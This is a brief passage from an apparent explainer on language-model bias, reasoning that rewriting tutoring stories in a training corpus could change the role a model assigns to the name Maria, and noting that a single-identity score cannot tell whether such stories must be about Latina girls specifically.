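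The evidence about pronouns and jobs makes it plausible that rewriting enough tutoring stories in a corpus would change Maria's role. A score for a single identity cannot show whether the stories would need to be about Latina girls in particular or whether stories about Latino boys would work as well.
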